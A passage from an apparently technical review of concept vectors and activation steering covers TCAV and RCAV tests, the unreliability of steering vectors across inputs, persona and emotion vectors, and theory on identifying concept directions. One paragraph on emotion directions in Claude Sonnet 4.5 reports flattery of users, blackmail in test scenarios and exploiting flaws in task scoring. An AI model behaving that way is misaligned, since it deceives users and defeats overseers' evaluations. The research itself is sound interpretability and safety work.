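s = p(a + αv) − p(a)

Here p is the probability that the remaining layers assign to the class. In the main experiments, α was 10.

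To check the scores, Pfau and colleagues needed images on which they could measure a network's true sensitivity to a concept. They took slides of lymph node tissue, raised the contrast of the cancerous ones, and trained a network to detect cancer, so that it could use contrast as a shortcut. They changed the contrast of each test image by 3 percent and recorded how much the prediction changed. For a second test, they overlaid textures such as spirals and zigzags on pictures of clothes, and gradually blended one texture into another.

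A good method should give higher scores to images whose predictions changed more. The table shows the percentage of image pairs that each method put in the right order, where guessing would get 50%.

| Images | Layer | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Early | 92 | 45 |
| Tissue | Middle (Mixed 5c) | 89 | 68 |
| Tissue | Middle (Mixed 6d) | 83 | 69 |
| Tissue | Late | 91 | 70 |
| Clothes | Main result | 64 | 53 |

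The paper's main comparison for the tissue images uses the early layer, where TCAV did worst. In the other layers, TCAV did better than guessing but clearly worse than RCAV.

Pfau and colleagues' results cast doubt on their explanation that TCAV did worse because it assumes the output changes linearly. The average change in probability was 0.00002 for a step of 0.1, 0.0002 for a step of 1 and 0.002 for a step of 10, so it grew in proportion to the step. A step of 0.1 also ordered 81 percent of the pairs correctly, and a slope should do about as well as a step that small. Part of the gap may arise because their version of TCAV uses the cosine similarity between the gradient and the CAV, which discards the gradient's length. The experiment supports measuring the size of the change for each image, but it is weaker evidence that small slopes are misleading because the network is nonlinear.

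Pfau and colleagues also noticed that random vectors gave non-zero scores, so they test a CAV against others trained on the same images with shuffled labels. A concept counts as significant only if few of the shuffled CAVs have an average effect as consistent as the real one's. This is close to the stricter control suggested earlier for TCAV, because the shuffled CAVs reflect incidental differences between arbitrary groups of images.

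The test used textures that probably don't affect the network's predictions for the class "great white shark". The table gives the percentage of texture results that were still significant, before any correction for multiple tests.

| Comparison | RCAV | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| t-test, as in TCAV | 93 | 100 |
| Random directions | 40 | 80 |
| CAVs from shuffled labels | 13 | 60 |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of comparison. With shuffled labels, RCAV gave no false positives after correction for multiple tests. There were only 15 results (three textures in five layers), and it isn't certain that the network ignores texture on sharks. But random directions were a much more lenient control than shuffled labels. This is probably because shuffled CAVs are computed from real activations, so they tend to point in directions along which the activations vary, while most random directions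 do not.

### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

Researchers can also intervene to make a classifier ignore a feature. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) deals with classifiers that recognize a class by an artefact in the pictures. Its title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The paper proposes finding such artefacts by statistically analysing many explanations of a classifier's decisions, then reducing the network's reliance on them. This can be done by training the network further, or by inserting a layer into the trained network that stops information about the artefact from reaching later layers. The paper reports that these methods significantly reduced the reliance on artefacts, and it analyses biases in ImageNet and in collections of face photographs and skin lesion images.

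If a direction represents the artefact, the inserted layer can be the projection described earlier. Its success depends on how well the direction isolates the artefact. Suppose a ruler in the picture adds (1, 0) to the activations, melanoma adds (0, 1), and the melanoma logit is the sum of the two coordinates, so the network wrongly gives a ruler the same weight as a melanoma. If rulers appear more often in melanoma pictures, the ruler direction might be estimated as (1, 0.3). Projecting it out changes the ruler's contribution to the logit from 1 to −0.19, which nearly removes the shortcut but makes a ruler count slightly against melanoma. The contribution of melanoma itself also falls, from 1 to 0.64. A test that only measures the network's response to rulers would miss most of this damage, so accuracy on pictures without rulers needs to be checked as well.

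### The first steering results in language models

The early steering papers mostly reported averages. For example, the corrigibility vector of Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of corrigible answers by 0.26.

These results established that adding a vector can change what a model writes, often in the intended direction. They did not establish on what share of questions it does so. An average rise of 0.26 could mean that the probability rose by about that much on every question, or that it rose by 0.4 on eight questions out of ten and fell by 0.3 on the other two. The difference matters to someone who relies on a steering vector to keep a model honest.

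### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of steering on each input. They applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion), using 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which describe a behaviour or a personality trait. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

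For each question, they take the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour and subtract the logit of the one that doesn't. If only these two answers are possible, a difference of 0 means they are equally likely, and a difference of 1 gives the matching answer a probability of 73 percent. They measure this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means each unit of steering strength adds 2 to the difference, while a negative slope means the vector lowers the difference when it should raise it.

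Steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. Every dataset had some questions with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost half did. In a dataset about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, the slopes fell into two clusters. For corrigibility, most questions had slopes near the median.

Braun found much the same on 36 of these behaviours in the same Llama 2 model. At a strength of 1, steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across individual behaviours. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to shift the model each way on roughly half of the questions, so on the worst datasets the steering vector had no consistent effect.

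Counting how many inputs move in each direction predates the steering papers. TCAV's score is the share of inputs with a given sign of the slope, and RCAV counts inputs by the sign of the change after a real step. If steering moves a third of the questions the wrong way, the corresponding RCAV share would be about two thirds. The early steering studies reported how far the output moved on average, which TCAV does not measure, but not how often it moved in the right direction.

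Some of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters in the training pairs, and also "yes" and "no" where these were the answers, but the vectors still worked better for some answers than for others. The corrigibility vector had more effect when the matching answer was "B", and the vector for a dataset about self-awareness had more effect when it was "A". These differences accounted for much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

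A preference for "yes" can reverse a vector's effect on some questions. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour and 1.5 in favour of "yes". The total effect is 2 when "yes" is the answer that matches the behaviour and −1 when "no" is. The average over a balanced test set is 0.5, even though the vector makes the behaviour less likely on half of the questions.

Steering had almost no effect on some behaviours. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or poor in quality, that the model may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

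### Changed prompts

People who use a steering vector will apply it to prompts unlike the ones it was computed from. Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors still work on such prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. In the hardest cases, they computed a vector with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it with a user instruction that discouraged it, or the reverse.

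Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt tended to remain easy to steer under a changed one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen. But the steering effects were weaker on average after the change, particularly in Qwen.

The vectors also transferred less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. The correlation was weak in Llama 2 (−0.26) and somewhat stronger in Qwen (−0.46). This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

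Steerability was also correlated between the two models, at 0.77 for the original prompts and 0.59 for the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. That is plausible, but each dataset supplies both the behaviour and the wording of the questions, so the correlation doesn't show whether a behaviour is hard to steer or the dataset describes it badly.

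Testing a steering vector on new prompts also tests the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that one direction represents a concept everywhere. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a vector that works on the prompts it came from is evidence only of a locally linear effect. A vector that fails on a new prompt counts against the hypothesis, or at least against the claim that the researcher has found the right direction.

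### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Braun looked for properties of the training examples that would predict whether a vector works. One of them is how well the individual contrast pairs agree. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activation vectors of pair i, and s the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. The agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and s:

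agreement = (1/n) Σ (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead give the vector (1, 0) and an agreement of 0.32. All four differences are equally long, but the second two mostly cancel out when averaged.

Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect. Both rank correlations were statistically significant. Braun also compared the lengths of the single differences with the length of the steering vector. The differences were about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences for a behaviour are all about equally long, these ratios correspond to an agreement of about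 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively. Pure noise would give about 0.04 with the 500 pairs he used, so the differences had some direction in common even for the least steerable behaviours.

The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Braun projects both groups onto the direction and divides the distance between their averages by their typical spread:

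d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

If the two groups have averages of 1 and −1 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. A higher d′ was again associated with larger and more reliable effects.

The difference would have been harder to see with a trained classifier, because linear classifiers separated the positive and negative activations almost completely even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. But this separation was measured on the classifiers' own training data, 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, so it is as uninformative as the perfect training accuracy of the image classifiers described earlier.

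In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups. They also used Braun's measure of agreement and an estimate of how many dimensions the paired differences occupy. The table gives the correlation of each measure with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer.

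| Model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Agreement | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. The correlation was about as high after adjusting for differences between layers or between datasets. Braun's finding therefore extends beyond Llama 2, though the largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters and all the tests are multiple choice.

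Part of the relationship between agreement and steerability may come from how they are measured. When the single differences agree, they cancel out less, so the steering vector is longer and a strength of 1 changes the activations more. Relative to the single differences, the vectors for Braun's most steerable behaviours were at least twice as long as those for the least steerable, so one would expect larger effects even if every vector had the same effect per unit of length. The same applies to the signal-to-noise ratio, which grows with the square of the vector's length. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by rescaling their vectors to a common length. Agreement also predicts how many questions move the wrong way, and this result is more convincing because length can't easily explain it.

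High agreement doesn't guarantee that the direction represents the behaviour either. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known true direction and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the signal-to-noise ratio and how closely the computed vector matched that direction. In their simulation, everything other than the true direction was random noise. If the positive texts were consistently longer than the negative ones, the length difference would also raise the ratio, and the vector would point partly towards longer texts.

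When Braun put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour in front of every question, the activation differences agreed much better across pairs. For two of the prompt types with these instructions, a vector from only 10 pairs was almost identical to one from the full set for most behaviours. Yet vectors from prompts with instructions steered no better on average than the others. The instructions were the same for every pair, so part of the agreement may reflect their wording. Agreement seems useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but raising it by changing the format does not make steering more reliable.

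Pfau and colleagues had already made a similar measurement in image classifiers. They edited each picture, recorded the change in its activations, and calculated how well a single direction reproduced all the changes. By their measure, one direction captured 37 to 84 percent of the changes for contrast in the tissue images, depending on the layer, but only 24 to 44 percent for textures on clothes. RCAV also did worse on the clothes. They concluded that no CAV can work well where a concept changes the activations in a different direction for each image. Braun later gave the same explanation for unreliable steering vectors.

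### Side effects and random vectors

A steering vector can produce the intended behaviour and still make the model worse. Panickssery and colleagues noted that very large steering strengths made the text less fluent. A 2024 paper by Asa Cooper Stickland and others, cited in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), found that steering modestly lowered performance on other tasks. Multiple-choice tests can't detect a loss of fluency because they compare the logits of two answers and don't require the model to write a sentence. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that the behaviours with the best separation might be easy to steer, but that steering them might still make the text less fluent.

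The average effect can also hide differences between vectors. Braun's seven prompt types produced vectors with similar average effects, but the correlations between their effects on individual questions were mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors for the same behaviour could therefore have nearly the same average effect while helping on different questions, so replacing one with the other would change many individual answers.

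To judge how much of an effect comes from the concept, researchers need to compare the concept vector with others of the same length. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding random directions barely raised the model's truthfulness score. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun includes random vectors in their main comparisons.

If a random vector of the same length garbles the text as much as the steering vector does, the damage comes from the size of the step rather than the concept. But outperforming a random vector is weak evidence that a steering vector captures the intended concept. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so it usually has little effect on a particular pair of answers.

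Shuffling the labels, as Pfau and colleagues did for CAVs, would be a stricter test. A researcher would swap the positive and negative text in a random half of the contrast pairs and compute the vector as usual. The behaviour would mostly cancel out, but the vector would still contain other differences between the paired texts, such as letters and wording. With 250 pairs, the shuffled vector would be about a sixteenth as long as the difference for a typical single pair, while the real vectors for the most steerable behaviours are about half as long as that difference. The researcher would therefore have to rescale the shuffled vector before comparing their effects. If a real vector clearly outperforms many shuffled ones, it has picked up something consistent in the labels, although this could still be an artefact that correlates with them.

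### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and others introduced in 2025, use the difference of means to find directions for a model's character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the user only has to describe a trait in ordinary language, and an automatic procedure then produces the contrasting activations.

The textbook suggests using a negative strength when further training has given a model an unwanted trait, since changing the activations is easier than retraining. Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along each vector. Monitoring needs different evidence from steering, because a vector could detect flattery reliably without being a good way to prevent it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the best probe weights were similarly poor steering vectors.

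Later researchers computed ten vectors for the two poles of five standard personality traits, such as extraversion, and combined them by adding them together. The strength of each vector can be set independently only if the vectors are perpendicular. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 overlap, so adding one unit of each moves the activations 1.5 units along both. To get exactly one unit along each, a user would have to reduce both strengths to two thirds. The method that Zhang and colleagues developed for toxicity corrects for this kind of overlap automatically, but it assumes that each probe measures only its own concept.

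### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most steering studies use small open-weight models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

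Some of the resulting vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues collected emotionally neutral texts, found the directions along which the model's activations on them varied most, and projected these directions out of the emotion vectors. Unlike White's balancing of labelled photographs, this can remove unwanted content that nobody has identified. But it removes only what also varies in neutral text, so a story element that always accompanies grief would remain. Sofroniew and colleagues say the vectors probably still contain some artefacts of the stories.

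Activations along the emotion vectors generally depended on what a text meant, not just its wording. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, and the activations changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

They then tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, a type of rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

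The steering experiment split the activities in half and added an emotion vector only at the tokens naming the activities in one half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would then win about 77 percent of their comparisons with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added.

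The researchers added vectors half as long as a typical activation vector in several middle layers. Steering this strong might disturb the choice regardless of the vector's direction. But when they repeated the experiment with 35 emotions at the same strength, the size and direction of each effect closely followed the correlation they had measured without steering (r = 0.85). General disruption would not produce this pattern, so the comparison between emotions partly substitutes for a random baseline.

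It is less clear that each vector acts through its own emotion. Pleasant emotions were associated with liked activities and unpleasant ones with disliked activities, so a single pleasantness component, present in all 35 vectors to different degrees, could produce much of the correlation. The vectors were also added to the description of the activity, so steering may have changed how pleasant the activity seemed, as if the question had mentioned "blissful data entry", without changing the model's general preferences. Repeating the experiment with the shared pleasantness component removed would show how much of the correlation depends on the specific emotion.

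Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the emotion representations affect how often the model flatters users, blackmails someone in test scenarios, or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Safety work could therefore target these representations, but steering a model to sound calmer or happier may also change its other behaviour. The researchers call the patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply the model feels anything.

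### Steering that depends on the input

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every input. Braun argues that this is too simple for behaviours whose contrast pairs disagree. Suppose that raising a layer's first activation makes the matching answer more likely when the second activation is 1, but less likely when it is −1. The useful step is (1, 0) for some inputs and (−1, 0) for others. If both kinds are equally common, the difference of means is zero and there is nothing to add. A rule that adds the second activation to the first would move every input the right way:

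(a₁, a₂) → (a₁ + a₂, a₂)

This rule multiplies the activations by a matrix, and Braun names three methods from 2024 that use matrices in some form. A similar rule might be needed for the two clusters that Tan and colleagues found for immediate rewards. Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors and Zhang and colleagues' computed strengths, described earlier, also adapt to the input. Li and colleagues found that several perpendicular directions separate true answers from false ones, which is another reason to consider more than one dimension.

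The added flexibility increases the risk of overfitting. A steering vector for Llama 2 7B consists of 4,096 numbers, while an unrestricted matrix for the same layer has almost 17 million. A few hundred contrast pairs can't determine that many, so the matrix may fit quirks of the training prompts and fail on new ones. Limiting it to a few directions reduces this risk, but the researcher then has to choose the directions, and artefacts in the contrast pairs can affect them just as they can affect a single vector. Braun expects his predictors to hold for other methods that add a constant vector but is unsure about methods that use matrices.

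## What theory says a concept direction can identify

Steering can fail because the researcher computed the wrong direction, or because no single direction would have worked. Behavioural tests often can't show which. Mathematical results can help, but each depends on assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

### Classifier weights and the concept's direction

Suppose that a layer's first activation rises by 1 when a picture shows stripes, while the second doesn't respond to stripes at all. The concept's direction is then (1, 0). Both activations also rise with the picture's brightness, which has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to stripes, and the first has further noise of its own, also with a variance of 1. Together, brightness and noise have the covariance matrix

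Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

With enough pictures, the difference of means is (1, 0), because striped and unstriped pictures are equally bright on average. The best linear classifier has different weights. If the variation is normally distributed and the same in both groups, the weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹ (1, 0) = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] (1, 0) = (1, −1)

The classifier's direction is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction. The second activation measures brightness, so the classifier subtracts it from the first to cancel the brightness in that activation. Subtracting it halves the variance of the classifier's score and raises its accuracy from about 64 to 69 percent.

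The same weights make a poor steering vector because adding (1, −1) adds one unit of stripes but also lowers the activation for brightness. The weights can also mislead TCAV. If a class's logit depends only on the second activation, stripes have no effect on it, but its slope along (1, −1) is −1 for every image. Stripes therefore get a TCAV score of 0, as if they counted against the class. Collecting more random pictures makes the CAV less variable but does not remove its negative weight on brightness.

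Stefan Haufe and others described the problem in 2014 for linear models of brain scans. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied their argument to CAVs. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues instead predict each activation from the label. With t for the label and a for the activations, this gives

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

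When the label has only two values, v is exactly the difference between the two class means. Noise unrelated to the label provably doesn't change the expected value of v. Logistic regression and support vector machines, however, tend to give a tilted direction when the tilt reduces noise in the score.

The two methods also give different results when the activations have different scales. Suppose the concept's direction and the classifier's weights are both (1, 1), and we multiply the first activation by 10. The concept's direction becomes (10, 1), but the weights of a logistic regression become (0.1, 1), because a tenth of the original weight on that activation now gives the same score. The two vectors are now 79 degrees apart. Rescaling the activations before training helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers who train CAVs commonly skip this step.

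All of this assumes that the unwanted variation is independent of the concept. In the earlier example, stripes and grass were correlated, and the difference of means was (1, 0.6). If both activations also have a little independent noise, with a variance of 0.01, a least-squares classifier does better, with weights of about (1, 0.04). It almost ignores the grass because the first activation is enough to identify stripes. The difference of means is the safer choice when other features vary independently of the concept, but it can be worse when they are correlated with it.

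How much the two vectors differ also depends on how the classifier is trained. A common penalty on large weights effectively adds a constant λ to the variances in Σ, which changes the weights in the first example from (1, −1) to (1 + λ, −1). At λ = 9, the weight vector is only 6 degrees from the difference of means. Strong penalties might be one reason Wenkmann and Garreau found that different ways of computing a CAV gave very similar vectors.

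### Tests on image classifiers

Pahde and colleagues tested their method on images in which they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to 1 percent of the melanoma pictures in a skin lesion dataset, and brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays from one age group. They also generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part, such as a particular wing or beak.

The true direction comes from comparing the activations for each picture with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on all three sets of images, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. This was so even though the support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. Part of the advantage of the difference of means is built into the comparison, because if the concept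 is added to pictures at random, the difference of means estimates the average of the same changes that define the true direction.

The test with TCAV is less circular. A network can recognize the birds only by their defining parts, so the scores for these parts should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores of 0 or 1, while classifier weights gave less extreme scores. In ResNet-18, every method gave scores of 0 or 1.

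Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to remove shortcuts, by training the networks further with a penalty on the slope along the CAV. For the timestamps, the difference of means raised ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with a timestamp from 54 to 73 percent, while none of four kinds of classifier raised it above 60 percent. But the difference of means also lowered accuracy on pictures without timestamps from 84 to 76 percent, while the classifiers kept it at 82 percent or more. On the X-rays, logistic regression removed the shortcut better than the difference of means. A more accurate direction for the artefact seems to help, but penalizing it can damage information the network needs.

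These results offer a reason to use the difference of means in steering. Noise cancellation helps a classifier detect a concept, but it is a drawback in a steering vector, which has to change the concept. In Li and colleagues' experiment on truthfulness, the difference of means steered much better than the probe weights, which fits this account. The matched texts in contrast pairs also make the independence assumption more plausible. But Pahde and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The early steering papers mostly cite arithmetic on word vectors as the source of their method, so the theory may explain why the difference of means works well without being the reason researchers chose it.

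### The same concept in two layers

Even an accurate direction belongs to one layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked when vectors in two different layers can have exactly the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between the layers, u a vector in the earlier layer and v a vector in the later one. Adding u to the earlier layer has the same effect as adding v to the later one if

f(a + u) = f(a) + v

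for all activations a. They assume that f is differentiable and that neither vector is zero, and prove that this is possible only if f has the form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where M is a matrix, b is a constant vector and g is periodic, meaning that g(a + u) = g(a). The proof starts by differentiating the first equation. Since v is constant, it disappears, so f must have the same derivative at a + u as at a. The derivative therefore repeats each time u is added, and integrating it gives a repeating part and a linear part.

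The nonlinear function f(a) = 2a + sin(2πa) has this form, and adding 1 to a always raises f(a) by 2. A ReLU, the function in many image classifiers that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not have this form. Adding 1 to its input raises the output by 1 if the input was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3, so no single v matches all three changes.

In the "linear plus periodic" form, g has to repeat only in the direction of u, so the layers in between can be arbitrarily nonlinear in other directions. For example, f(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + a₂² is nonlinear in the second activation, but adding (1, 0) always raises it by 1. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a steering vector would pass through the layers in between unchanged if their outputs didn't depend on it. Their outputs do depend on it, if only because the layers rescale the stream, but this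 additive structure may help explain why the layer-13 vector of Panickssery and colleagues also worked in other layers.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how far real CAVs are from this ideal. They took CAVs for stripes from two layers near the end of ResNet-50 and calculated the distance between f(a + u) and f(a) + v, keeping the steps small so that the activations stayed in their normal range. The distance was smaller than for CAVs from random images or for random directions, so the two stripes CAVs were related. They were not interchangeable, because the distance was above zero, and using an optimiser to find a better v reduced it without eliminating it.

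Two CAVs can give the same TCAV score without exact equality if their slopes have the same signs. In Nicolson and colleagues' tests, most layers agreed on whether a concept helped or hurt a class. The proof explains why layers can disagree even when a classifier detects the concept well in each, but it doesn't imply that they usually will.

### Vectors with the same effect on behaviour

Two vectors have the same effect on an output if they differ only along directions the output doesn't depend on. For example, if the later layers use only the first activation, (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although they are 79 degrees apart.

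Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to language models. For a small steering strength α, adding αv changes the logits by approximately

αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that contains the slope of every logit with respect to every activation. If J v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ change the logits equally, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J. If it contains any vector other than zero, infinitely many steering vectors with different directions have the same effect.

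However, the null space might contain only the zero vector. A language model has more logits than residual-stream dimensions, so every direction could affect at least one logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J has low effective rank, but directions that have little effect on the logits could still have some.

The Jacobian also changes with the prompt. If the output is a₁ for one prompt and a₁ + a₂ for another, adding (1, 0) raises the output by 1 for both prompts, while adding (1, 5) raises it by 1 for the first and 6 for the second. Two steering vectors are indistinguishable only if their difference is in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt, so testing more prompts and more kinds of output narrows the possible directions.

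They describe a related ambiguity that doesn't depend on small steps. If someone multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and uses the inverse to compensate in the next layer's weights, the network's outputs stay the same but its concept directions change. For example, multiplying the first activation by 10 turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Cosine similarities therefore depend partly on the coordinates that training happened to produce, which is a reason to interpret them cautiously. The ambiguity is between two sets of weights, however, so it does not make two vectors in one network equivalent.

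### Experiments on two models and five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector as the difference of means from 50 contrast pairs in a middle layer. They then added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector, and used text classifiers to score how strongly the outputs showed the trait.

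They report the difference in scores as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 50 random vectors per trait, the ten averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three were above 0.2.

These results are consistent with the theory but don't test it directly, because a random perpendicular vector is not necessarily in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how the activations varied over 200 prompts, and found that they varied noticeably in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But 200 points can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most dimensions would have shown no variation in any model of this size. Adding a vector along a direction in which normal activations don't vary can also affect the output.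 Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without noticeable variation match the null space of the Jacobian.

Another of their measurements suggests that the random vectors were not in the null space. They compared the next-token logits before steering, after steering, and then after adding a random perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. The table gives the distance each step moved the logits.

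| Trait | Llama, steering | Llama, random vector added | Qwen, steering | Qwen, random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 67.6 | 62.8 |
| Truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 75.7 | 64.6 |

In Qwen, the random vector changed the logits about as much as the steering vector did. A vector in the null space would have left them almost unchanged.

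Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that adding the random vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activations 1.41 times as far as adding the new one, so one would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction. All five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so random directions seem to matter less than the steering vectors in that model.

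They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d was below 0.27 for every trait. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and d was 0.19. The two vectors may share a useful component, but d would also be small if neither had much effect on sentiment. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing each vector with no steering.

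In another test with different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to compute the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers for these traits. That explanation is weak because calculating d involves dividing by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores would normally make d smaller.

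The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that a score for one trait isn't enough to identify a steering vector, which is narrower than the title suggests. Braun's seven prompt types also support this conclusion, because they gave different vectors with similar average effects. The ambiguity concerns what researchers can infer from behaviour alone. A researcher who computes a difference of means also sees the activations, and would get (1, 5) only if the contrasting texts differed by 5 in the second activation. But the researcher still doesn't know how much of that difference affects the behaviour.

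### The linear representation hypothesis

Park and colleagues define a concept direction by its effect on many words, which reduces this ambiguity. Let λ(x) be the vector that a language model computes for the text x just before it predicts a word, and γ(y) the vector it stores for the word y. The probability of the next word is

p(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). In this version, a concept is what distinguishes the two words in pairs such as "queen" and "king" or "woman" and "man". The hypothesis is that the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) are parallel.

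Suppose these differences are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and that French words differ from their English translations by (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log odds of the female word by 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, and doesn't change the log odds of French. Adding (1, 5) has the same effect on gender but also raises the log odds of French by 5. Park and colleagues require a steering vector to leave other concepts unchanged, so (1, 5) would not qualify. With enough other concepts to check, only one direction might meet this requirement.

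Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) summarize a further result in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. If a model has learned to match the odds between a concept and its opposite, all directions that make the concept more likely are parallel and correspond to the vector found by taking a difference of means. This would justify the usual steering method, but Bigelow and colleagues still call it unclear exactly why steering works. The definition of a concept covers differences between pairs of words and applies to the vector just before the output, but honesty is not such a difference, and researchers usually steer in the middle layers.

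Bigelow and colleagues tested a prediction about the size of steering effects. They treat a model's behaviour as depending on the odds it assigns to a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, against its absence c′. For a prompt x, these are

log odds = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

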